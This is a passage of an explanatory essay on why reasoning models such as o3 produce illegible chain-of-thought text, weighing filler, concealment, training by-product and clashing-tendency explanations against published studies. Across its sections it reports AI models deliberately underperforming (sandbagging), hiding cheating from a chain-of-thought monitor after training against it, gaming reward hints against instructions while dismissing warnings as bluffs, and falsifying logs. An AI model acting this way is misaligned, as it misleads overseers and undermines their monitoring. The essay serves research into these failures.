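Experiments show that meaningless tokens can help a model. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), long runs of repeated punctuation or separators in the prompt improved performance, particularly on reasoning tasks. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda inserted the same filler, such as a list of animals or numbers, between every question and its answer. They tested 13 models on three artificial tasks, and the filler raised accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points.

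In both experiments, though, the model had written no reasoning before the filler, so it had no stale approach to escape. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps the extra computation that additional tokens allow or a change in how the model processed the question. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* traces the effect mainly to the first layer of the network, which seems more like a general adjustment than a switch to a new approach. The results make it much more believable that filler can be useful, but they don't support the analogy of the walk.

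If filler helps, one might expect reinforcement learning to teach models to use it. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3-235B. Training gave the model strong preferences for particular filler, but the filler brought no benefit that lasted into later tests, so the preferences seem closer to a by-product of training than to a useful technique.

Particular words might also act as cues for a certain way of thinking. A commenter on 1a3orn's post, who chants "math math math" when trying to think about mathematics, suggests that a model could learn to use tokens in the same way. Unlike the need for distance, this would explain why o3 returns to the same few words. It would also fit the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that the benefit of filler depends on which filler is used and varies between models. But nobody has shown that "vantage" or "illusions" has such an effect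 in o3, and outsiders cannot test this without access to its reasoning.

The content of a chain of thought can have little effect on whether the answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after swapping the solutions between unrelated problems. On problems like those in training, the models still gave correct answers 82% of the time, though they never wrote a valid solution. The paper adds that useful reasoning may have taken place inside the network. A correct answer after a senseless passage therefore does not show that the passage had a hidden meaning.

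### Hiding the reasoning from readers

A model that has learned that people read its reasoning and act on what they find may have a reason to make that reasoning hard to read. 1a3orn thinks this is unlikely, because concealment helps the model only if developers train on the contents of the reasoning. If they do, the effect can be large. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading the chain of thought caught a lot of cheating, but that training a model against such a monitor led it to conceal the cheating.

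OpenAI says it is committed to not putting such pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. Safety fine-tuning could be a partial exception if its sample texts include reasoning. But imitating samples in plain English seems unlikely to teach a model to write "disclaim disclaim vantage".

1a3orn finds evidence against the idea that the purpose of the strange text is concealment. If it were, the text should be most common where the context most strongly suggests a human reader, and rarer in models trained only on mathematics. But the word "marinade" is at least as common when o3 works on science questions as in tests of its conduct, and small models trained only on mathematics learned to write gibberish under some settings in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*.

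Strange text is also a poor way for a model to hide something. A passage that repeats "illusions" ten times attracts attention, and an ordinary paragraph about data cleaning would attract less. In the sandbagging test, o3 wrote plainly, both before and after the loop, that it had underperformed on purpose.

Current models don't seem very good at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in 2026, describes tests in which 13 reasoning models were given instructions about how to reason, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. All of them followed the instructions poorly. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them helped only a little.

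Models also had less control over their reasoning text after more reinforcement learning and during longer reasoning. If the concealment hypothesis were right, one would expect more control in these conditions, because researchers have looked for strange text there and sometimes found it. The accompanying conference paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that models still fail when they have an incentive to evade a monitor instead of a direct request.

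These results are evidence against the idea that a model chooses to write obscurely to hide a particular thought. They are weaker evidence against a habit of obscurity, because a habit built up by reward over thousands of attempts would not require the model to follow instructions about its own reasoning. OpenAI also acknowledges that following instructions is only a stand-in for whether a model with bad aims of its own could evade a monitor.

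### Cutting out the illegible text

If the strange text is a private language or a context refresh, a model should do worse without it. 1a3orn expects a large loss if the text is a language, a moderate one if it is a refresh, and little or none if it is a spandrel. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), a study of 14 models, included a test that deleted the strange text.

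Ten of them were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1. Jose took very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. He divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade how illegible each chunk was. The scores in the published data run from 1 to 9. At 3 the text is somewhat condensed, and above 5 it becomes difficult for a monitor to follow.

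All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, but their final answers were always readable. DeepSeek V3, from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose attributed the change to reinforcement learning. Illegible text was more common on harder questions and towards the end of a chain of thought.

For the deletion test, Jose cut off QwQ's chains of thought where a chunk first scored 6 or more, then had the model answer immediately from what was left. Incorrect answers increased by 36%, and he concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the model.

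The result is also quoted as a 53% fall in accuracy. Both figures can be right, because the 53% is relative to the number of right answers and the other figure is relative to the number of wrong ones. If every answer is either right or wrong, the two figures agree for a model that starts with about 40% correct. A 53% fall takes it to 19%, and the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 81%, an increase of 36%. That starting point is plausible, since R1 got 36.6% of such questions right in the same study. But the grader could also mark answers as partly correct, so the real numbers may differ slightly.

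Jose then checked whether illegible reasoning led to correct answers more often than legible reasoning. He had QwQ answer each question 100 times and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness across the attempts at each question. The average correlation was r = 0.061. For a single question, a correlation of that size would mean that legibility accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 attempts each, correlations of 0.1 in either direction are common by chance.

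This is a problem for the idea of a superior private language, because attempts that used more of it should have succeeded more often. It doesn't contradict the deletion test, since someone who does a long calculation in Spanish may do no better than in English but would still struggle if half of the page were removed. Jose similarly thought the illegible text probably helped in some way without being more effective than ordinary language, and he noted that Claude performs very well with readable reasoning.

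### What the cut removes

A commenter on Jose's post pointed out a serious flaw in the deletion test. The test cuts a chain of thought at the first illegible chunk, which also removes any sensible reasoning after it. Suppose a model writes four clear chunks, one chunk of nonsense and three more clear chunks that finish the calculation. The test deletes the last three clear chunks along with the nonsense, so a fall in accuracy is unsurprising. The commenter suggested removing only the words that make no sense, and expected accuracy to drop only slightly.

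Jose answered that it is hard to know which words those are. When he asked a version of Claude to explain one of the garbled passages, it reported only that it was confused. Some words, such as "watchers", look like nonsense until one has read many other examples. He also repeated the test with 500-character chunks, so that less good text would be lost with each bad chunk, and got similar results. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the test still left out everything after the cut.

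He demanded an immediate answer because QwQ, if allowed to continue, often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed. This makes the loss even harder to interpret, because a model that has to stop early on a hard question will often get it wrong, however clearly it was writing. Cutting fully legible chains of thought at the same points would show how much of the 36% came from the interruption alone.

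Even a perfect edit would leave the model reading text unlike any it normally writes. Caleb Biddulph, a commenter on Jose's post, describes a model he worked with that assessed loan applications. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning, although he believed that this reasoning was useless. He thought the drop occurred simply because the model was answering under unfamiliar conditions.

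Biddulph proposes removing the illegible text and training the model on the edited versions until it is used to them. If accuracy recovers, the text had no important content. Another commenter is 90% confident that the loss of accuracy after this training would be at most 3% for any of the models in the study. Jose expects a larger loss where the reasoning is as illegible as o3's, though smaller than the one he measured. He had wanted to run a similar experiment but never did.

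### A second host and other graders

The study's results for R1 were much weaker when nostalgebraist re-ran that part on another host. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a mean illegibility score of 2.28 across three attempts at each of 100 questions, down from 4.305 in the original study. No chain of thought in the re-run scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were wordy or used difficult chemical notation.

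R1's gain in fully correct answers on the new host is small enough to be chance, with about 300 answers from each host. The fall in wrong answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is much harder to attribute to chance. The fall was largest on the questions where the original text had been least legible. On those with an average illegibility of 7 or more, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Both companies apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

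This makes it very unlikely that R1's strange text was a superior way of reasoning, because a model that needs such text should not improve when it disappears. In his reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose accepts that the first host was at fault and concedes that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He says he should have tested how well each host ran the model before choosing one.

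Jose still defends part of the argument. He says illegible reasoning could help a model reach an answer even if legible reasoning would have helped more, and that would still trouble anyone who has to monitor the model. nostalgebraist agrees that the new data don't rule out such a benefit, because they compare garbled reasoning with clear reasoning, not with stopping the reasoning early. Jose also thinks his results for QwQ depend less on the host, though he isn't confident.

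A post from April 2026, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, gives him some support on that point. Its author ran the original code again and found no garbled text from R1, but QwQ's reasoning scored at least as illegible as before. The scores were a problem because they depended on which model did the grading. GPT-4o gave consistent grades when it marked the same texts twice, but other models given the same instructions disagreed with it considerably.

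GPT-4o also gave higher illegibility scores for things that a person might not call illegible. QwQ's reasoning was much more likely to get a high score if it contained at least 100 Chinese characters, although another model checked a sample of the Chinese passages and found nearly all of them coherent. Reasoning that often used phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" also had higher scores, though these phrases usually mean that the model is revising its reasoning. Repetition, the feature that makes o3's reasoning so strange, made no clear difference to the scores.

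This changes the meaning of the deletion test on QwQ. Some of the text that Jose cut may have been sound reasoning in Chinese, or a passage where the model caught its own mistake. Removing either would produce more wrong answers.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports a test that gave QwQ one of its own chains of thought with nothing deleted, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. The more illegible chains of thought led to more correct answers, but they were also longer, and the advantage disappeared once length was taken into account. This result therefore doesn't show that the strange text helps.

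## The view that it is a by-product of training

No deletion test so far has shown that a model needs its strange text. If the model doesn't need it, training must have produced the text for some reason other than its usefulness, and 1a3orn describes two ways this could happen.

One possible explanation is that the incoherent text is a spandrel, a by-product that serves no purpose of its own. 1a3orn compares it to the habit of an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. A model might reason well about a long problem, repeat a word several times along the way, and still get the right answer. Training then reinforces the repetition along with the good reasoning, so the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat words the next time it reasons that way.

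The other explanation is natural drift. RLVR doesn't require a model to reason in English, so its wording could change even if the new wording is no more useful. Similarly, people isolated on an island for four centuries would end up speaking differently from their ancestors, but their new language need not suit the island any better.

A spandrel spreads because reward raises its probability, even if only by accident, so it should appear mainly in situations like those where the model happened to succeed. Drift can occur without reward favouring the new wording, so it should affect the wording more evenly, and separate training runs should change in different ways.

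### One advantage for the whole attempt

How easily a spandrel can form depends on how training assigns credit. A common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. For each attempt at a question, the algorithm computes a number called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

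Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. The numerator is the factor (R − b) from the simplest version of RLVR, and the denominator measures how much the rewards vary within the group. Training applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, making the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes five attempts and the first two are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.22, and each wrong one has about −0.82. If "marinade" appears once in both correct attempts and once in a wrong one, the total push on the word is

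1.225 + 1.225 − 0.816 ≈ +1.63

The word did not help, but this question makes it more likely. The total is only a rough count, because the effect of each push also depends on the context and on how likely the word already was.

Training can reinforce accidents much more strongly on hard questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, which makes the advantages larger. With 16 attempts per question, the number DeepSeek used for R1, a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 if half of the attempts succeed and about +3.87 if it is the only success. Everything in the only correct attempt, including any nonsense, is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly as it would be if half of the attempts had succeeded.

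The original GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a long attempt counts for less. Suppose "marinade" appears once in a correct attempt of 1,000 tokens and once in each of two wrong attempts of 4,000 tokens. Without the division, the total push would be 1.22 − 1.63, or about −0.41. With it, the total is

1.22/1,000 − 1.63/4,000 ≈ +0.0008

The sign changes, so the word becomes more likely even though it appeared in more failures than successes. Rambling failures therefore discourage nonsense less than one might expect.

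Developers could give a bad step of reasoning less credit than a good one. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that allows this by having another model score each step. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek avoided such scoring models for reasoning tasks because models in large-scale training find ways to exploit them.

### Why a lucky word needs more than luck

The +1.63 in the example came from a lucky arrangement. If "marinade" appears in three of the five attempts and has nothing to do with success, there are ten equally likely ways for it to be distributed:

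| Attempts that contain the word | Number of ways | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct ones and one wrong one | 3 | +1.63 |
| One correct one and two wrong ones | 6 | −0.41 |
| All three wrong ones | 1 | −2.45 |

The push averages zero across the ten attempts and is slightly negative in most of them. So the argument that training rewards everything in a successful attempt is incomplete, because training also discourages everything in a failed one.

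The pushes don't cancel exactly, though. After 100 questions like this, the running total would typically be about 12 away from zero, in either direction, and after 10,000 questions about 120. This accumulated noise of training is one way to picture drift. If the word had even a slight lean towards success, worth +0.1 per question on average, the lean would add 1,000 over 10,000 questions, far more than the noise. A spandrel needs a lean like this, unless an early run of luck established the spandrel and nothing later removed it.

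A lean could come from a correlation with long attempts. Imagine a hard problem on which the model gives up early half of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. In the other half it persists and succeeds in 30%. The overall success rate is 20%, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one −0.5. If "marinade" appears only when the model persists, its average push per appearance is

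0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25

This overstates the effect, however. The words the model could have written in place of "marinade" also get +0.25 on average. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so raising all the candidates equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. The habit can grow only if training strengthens it indirectly. For example, the parameters that make the model persist might also make it stumble, in which case rewarding persistence would increase stumbling. In biology, too, a spandrel is a feature that comes along with another feature that selection favoured.

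*CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, found that the model's longer attempts were more likely to fail. A habit that appeared only in long attempts would then tend to appear in failed ones.

Luck can still establish a habit if training never corrects it. A word that appears in all five attempts gets a total push of zero in the simple count, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Once every attempt has the habit, there are none without it for comparison, so GRPO would not correct it even if the habit slightly lowered the success rate on every question.

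### Reasoning that has outlived its use

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that much of the text in a chain of thought is better understood as a leftover from training that was once correlated with reward but now serves no purpose. He had previously assumed that reinforcement learning would make a chain of thought efficient, with every token directly useful to the model. The term "vestigial" refers to organs such as the human appendix, which remain after losing their original use.

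His main example is the loan model described earlier, which earned reward by following a hidden rule such as approving only Canadian applicants. Early in training, the model might approve a Canadian by chance after writing about the applicant's income. The reward strengthens both the approval and the text about income. Later, the network learns to respond to nationality within the single pass that produces its answer. The text no longer affects the decision, but removing it wouldn't earn more reward, so it stays.

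There is fairly good evidence for Biddulph's view that unfamiliar conditions caused at least part of the drop in accuracy when the model answered without its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 81.3% when the prompt asked only for a recommendation, and to 73.6% when the prompt still asked for a written analysis. The same reasoning was missing in both cases, so the difference of almost eight points came from the prompt. But even the smaller drop, of 18 points, could mean that the reasoning contributed to the model's answers.

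Andy Arditi and colleagues, who built the loan experiment, also reported a result on where the wording came from. They trained models on different hidden rules and counted how often each model mentioned the attribute its rule depended on. The models came to mention the attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones.

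For instance, if the rule is to approve only applicants with negative net income, a model that mentions income will probably wrongly favour applicants who have more of it. Training therefore discouraged the model from mentioning income, even though the rule depended on it. This is direct evidence that early correlations can shape a chain of thought, but all the text was ordinary English, and the result doesn't show how a word like "marinade" would enter it.

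A penalty on length would probably remove most vestigial text. One commenter on Biddulph's post expects such text to be rare in models trained with a length penalty, as long as the questions resemble those in training and only the outcome earns reward. Biddulph agrees that a penalty would likely work, but advises against it because it could teach a model to hide more reasoning in fewer tokens.

He also mentions a case that doesn't fit his account well. In OpenAI's experiment on training against a monitor, the model dropped small words such as "the" and "is", as if to save space, while still writing a long and apparently pointless attempt at the problem. He suggests that some attempts ran out of room, and that this taught the model to trim words but not to abandon useless lines of thought.

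In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose calls the strange tokens "vestigially useful", but he means something different from Biddulph. He thinks the tokens aren't part of the reasoning but may help by triggering extra passes through the network, in which reasoning can take place. He expects performance to be slightly worse without them. Vestigial text in Biddulph's sense has no present use, so removing it should not hurt a model that has adjusted to its absence. Jose considers his view a version of the spandrel hypothesis, but it is closer to the idea of useful filler.

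### Growing nonsense in small models

Researchers in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried to make models produce strange text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes their experiments on two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, usually with 128 questions per step and five attempts at each. Many of the questions were arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

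Their most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature, the number that the logits are divided by before the softmax. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the probability of the most likely token from 67% to 56% and raises that of the least likely from 9% to 15%. The relative gain is much larger for very unlikely tokens, and a token whose logit is 10 below the highest becomes 28 times more likely relative to the top token.

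The researchers also added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable text, at a temperature of 1.5. In several runs, the models wrote more and more odd tokens while their accuracy stayed level or rose. In one problem, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240, and earns $80 a week. The model correctly worked out that she needs another $560, which will take her seven weeks to earn, but between the steps it wrote fragments of computer code and of Korean, Thai and other scripts.

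The researchers concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense, because the steps needed for the answer were nearly always there in plain English. This conclusion is reasonable for problems so simple that anyone can check every step, but the researchers did not test it by deleting the nonsense. They suggest a better experiment, which is to train one copy of the original model on the full texts and another on texts without the nonsense, and compare the two.

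The entropy bonus makes these runs weaker evidence that the strange text is a by-product of training, because it directly rewarded unpredictable text, including nonsense. The researchers saw little or no strange text on the school problems when they removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3.

A longer run on a larger and more varied set of problems is more informative. It used a temperature of 1.5 but no bonus, and after about 64,000 problems the model wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1. The model had learned to produce the odd tokens, so they were no longer just an effect of noisy sampling. The researchers don't know why this run didn't need the bonus. They also note that on problems the models got wrong, a comparison model trained at a temperature of 1 wrote less readable text than this one.

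Some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase meaning "does not mean", became common in runs that started from different random seeds. Pure drift should have produced different tokens in each run, so something in the original model or the training questions must have made these tokens more likely to become common. That could also help explain why o3 uses a small set of words unusually often, although the words the SPAR models overused were mostly foreign words and programming terms, not English words with altered meanings.

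In another experiment, the SPAR team reversed the sign of the usual penalty for moving away from a model's original behaviour, so the models were rewarded for diverging. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a reference model. The models often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long string of junk, such as an exclamation mark and a dollar sign repeated hundreds of times. However, they often stayed readable to the end of training when the sampling temperature was 0.3.

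This loop has a known cause: training rewarded both ordinary correct reasoning and departure from ordinary text, which might seem to conflict. Adding junk after the answer was an easy way to diverge without putting the answer at risk. The models reasoned first and then diverged, rather than mixing the two into incoherent reasoning, so opposed pressures in training don't necessarily produce a clash in the text.

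The attempts to shorten the reasoning, described earlier, did not produce a compressed working language. Pressure to lengthen it may be more likely to produce nonsense. A reader of the SPAR post trained a small Qwen model to make forecasts and found that its reasoning kept getting shorter, because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. He then added a penalty for reasoning outside a certain length range.

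With a target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, the reasoning stayed normal. A target of 1,000 made it strange, and 1,600 produced complete gibberish. A model that has to fill space when it has nothing useful to write could easily develop such a habit. But the reader's report was informal, and he had deleted his logs. The 7-billion-parameter SPAR model also had to pad its answers to reach a 500-token target, and it sometimes did so in good English by inventing a second problem to solve.

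Another commenter expects that a model trained for long enough would start to use its nonsense text because it was already there. If so, deleting that text could make no difference early in training but hurt the same model's performance later.

### Evidence from Meta and DeepSeek

The SPAR researchers acknowledge that their settings were unrealistic, but Meta saw something similar when it trained a model for actual use in research. According to *CWM*, gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, but it can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". Meta saw this especially in software engineering tasks, where the model works through up to 128 rounds of reasoning and tool use before it gets a reward. A single success then reinforces a very large number of tokens, any of which could be nonsense.

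Meta's version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of each attempt. These divisions can amplify an accident, as the examples above show, but they are probably not necessary for gibberish to spread.

To stop the growth in gibberish, Meta discarded any attempt containing a token that was both rare in general and very unlikely in its context, with a probability below about one in a million. The growth stopped, which is good evidence that it came from reinforcing those attempts. This doesn't show that the gibberish was useless, because the filter would have blocked a useful private language too. CWM also has only a few sentences on the gibberish, with no examples or measurements of how common it was.

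Drift is more likely when nothing holds the model to its original wording. The commenter who gave the example of the lunar lander thinks drift is unlikely in GRPO because of the KL penalty. But *CWM* reports that Meta found the penalty unnecessary and left it out. DeepSeek did use one for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty mostly kept the model close to a recent version of itself. That would slow drift without preventing it.

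R1-Zero earned reward only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the original model's training on several languages. The reward that the company added for R1, to keep its reasoning in one language, is a simple share:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

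A chain of thought of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language would score 0.95.

1a3orn predicts that if drift alone changed the language, penalizing the change shouldn't lower performance. R1 performed slightly worse when it was rewarded for keeping to one language, which suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation. This evidence is weak because the extra reward could lower performance even if mixing languages was useless.

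Suppose five attempts all get the right answer, four of them entirely in English and one with 5% of its words in Chinese. Their correctness rewards are equal, so only the language reward differs. Because its standard deviation is just 0.02, the GRPO formula gives the attempt with some Chinese an advantage of −2. This penalizes a correct answer more than the wrong answers were penalized in the first example. Training could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat by discouraging good reasoning that contains a few Chinese words.

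DeepSeek also had to lower the sampling temperature to 0.7 in the second stage of R1's training, because higher temperatures led to incoherent text. This agrees with the SPAR finding that temperature matters, and R1 is a far larger model. But R1 wrote this text during training, and it does not show that the model learned to write incoherently. The token soup in Jose's study doesn't show this either, because most of it came from a badly configured host.

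### Compared with a clash of tendencies

Training by-products explain o3's recurring vocabulary better than conflicting tendencies do. Any word that becomes common early in training can stay common, even if it makes no sense where it appears. That would account for "marinade" in o3's science puzzles, and for nonsense in a problem like Carrie's, where it is hard to name two tendencies that would conflict.

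By-product explanations also account for why incoherent text increases during training, which conflicting tendencies alone should not cause on familiar kinds of questions. The SPAR models wrote more of it as they trained on school arithmetic, though only under unusual settings. Meta saw gibberish increase late in training under more realistic settings.

A conflict between learned tendencies explains the timing better, because the "vantage" loop came soon after o3 noted that it had underperformed on purpose. A by-product of training could appear at the same point, but only if o3 had often faltered at similar dilemmas in training and then earned reward. Drift does not explain why the text broke down there and then recovered.

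Answer thrashing is harder to explain as a by-product of training. A by-product can survive because it is harmless, but a model that writes an answer it has just rejected will often lose the reward, so training should discourage the habit. The protests are also hard to explain as filler, because the model correctly identifies in them what is going wrong. In the 81.0 milliwatt case, something in the model kept producing the number while something else registered that it was wrong, which at least resembles two tendencies active at once.

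## Whether one network holds several separable tendencies

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to how many tendencies a model has, even when there seem to be two, as in answer thrashing. A route planner that chooses the motorway at night and side streets at rush hour is only minimising journey time. Similarly, a model that admits to sandbagging in one test and conceals it in another could be following a single rule that depends on the circumstances. Such a rule would not be enough for the clash hypothesis, which requires tendencies that can be active separately.

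To show that one network can hold several separable tendencies, researchers would have to find the activity inside it that belongs to each tendency. They would then have to turn each one up or down while leaving the others alone, and check that the behaviour changes to match. Almost any large edit disrupts a network, so an edit that weakens one tendency is poor evidence of separability if it weakens everything else too.

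### A network drawn to the cheese and to the corner

Some of the earliest evidence of this kind comes from a small maze-solving network, with 3.5 million parameters, that Langosco and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project supervised by Turner, one of the originators of shard theory. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. In training, it earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for that corner therefore earned much the same rewards as heading for the cheese.

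When the cheese was away from the corner, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would have been wrong in 28.6% of these mazes, while a statistical model using only three distances was wrong in 17.6%.

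The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path. If the network were planning the shortest route, only the number of steps should matter, since it can't go through walls. Shard theory fits this result better, because the sight of cheese nearby could activate a tendency to go to it. But a single crude rule that weighs closeness against direction could produce the same pattern, so the statistics don't show that the network has two tendencies.

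The evidence from inside the network is better. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers found by eye that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese. To test whether the network used them, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, although the changes in the same-place cases suggest that they carry some other information too.

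Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage often made it ignore the real cheese and head for the corresponding part of the maze. This was less effective for places far from the route to the corner. To measure how well it worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

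Editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 per move, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If every move had these probabilities, the network would follow a whole ten-move path about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also help it find cheese.

Finally, the researchers tried to adjust the two tendencies separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting the difference while the network was running made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference strengthened the corner's pull, while subtracting it had no effect. The researchers were surprised that the two effective edits didn't interfere with each other when applied together.

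This is close to the evidence required to support the clash hypothesis, but both successful edits shifted the network's behaviour from the cheese towards the corner. Combining them therefore doesn't show that researchers can control each tendency independently. It is safer to conclude that the network has parts for finding cheese, which researchers can locate, weaken and redirect, and that something else draws it to the corner.

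### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides similar evidence from the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a familiar name. They traced how some features strengthen or suppress others as the model processes a question about a person and produces the next token.

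By default, a group of "can't answer" features is active, and the model replies that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. The model doesn't know the name "Michael Batkin", so the "can't answer" features stay active and it declines.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently claimed that he plays chess. It also invented answers when they inhibited the "can't answer" features. The same failure can occur without intervention, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly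 active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

These results meet the requirements better than the maze edits, because the researchers found both parts of the mechanism and could push the model towards answering or declining. However, their edits had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

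Each tendency can also be traced to a probable source, which nobody has done for "marinade". Learning to predict text requires a model to always guess the next word, while later training teaches it to decline questions it can't answer. One tendency suppresses the other inside the network, and when this misfires, the model writes something fluent but false. The study therefore supports the idea that the tendencies are separable, but not that a conflict between them makes text incoherent.

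Separate parts of a network aren't necessarily separate tendencies. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Both paths contribute to the same task, and they don't conflict.

Other abilities are less separate than they appear. Claude uses the same core features for smallness and oppositeness in English, French and Chinese, and the proportion of features it shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. So if a model switches to Chinese in the middle of a sentence, the switch could come from a late step, where the network turns shared ideas into words, rather than from a Chinese tendency taking over from an English one.

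### A preference for hints about reward

A third study, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tested o3 itself. In this 2026 post, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a small test in which a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about what would earn reward. A model's gaming rate was how often it followed the hint, which meant answering with an odd number. The researchers compared the released o3 with two checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training. Both came from capability training, a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model better at tasks, before any safety training.

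The later checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than both the earlier one and the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates substantially, but the later checkpoint still had the highest rate.

It seems unlikely that the model followed the hint simply because it was conspicuous, since the model ignored the hint when the researchers replaced "reward" with something undesirable, such as a cost or a loss. During training, it also became more likely to exploit hints about a "score" or a "grade". By the end of capability training, it would even use its reasoning to decode and follow a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being hard to read.

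The model still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that people would review its reasoning. In some cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

Capability training therefore strengthened a disposition that direct instructions could not fully override. The disposition also depends on context, as shard theory would predict. But the researchers warn that the test partly measures how the model tends to interpret the prompt. If it takes the hint as the better guide to what the developers want, it may have a single aim and a mistaken belief. They doubt that the model is just confused, since it sometimes followed the hint even after being told very explicitly that this was unwanted.

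The released o3's lower gaming rate could mean that safety training removed the disposition to game, or that it left the disposition in place and added something that suppresses it in certain situations, much as familiar names suppress Claude's default refusal. o3 would still contain two separable tendencies only in the second case.

OpenAI's post on metagaming uses the term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model is given. The table shows the post's figures for how often metagaming appeared at the end of capability training and in the deployed o3, after safety training.

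| Test | End of capability training | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

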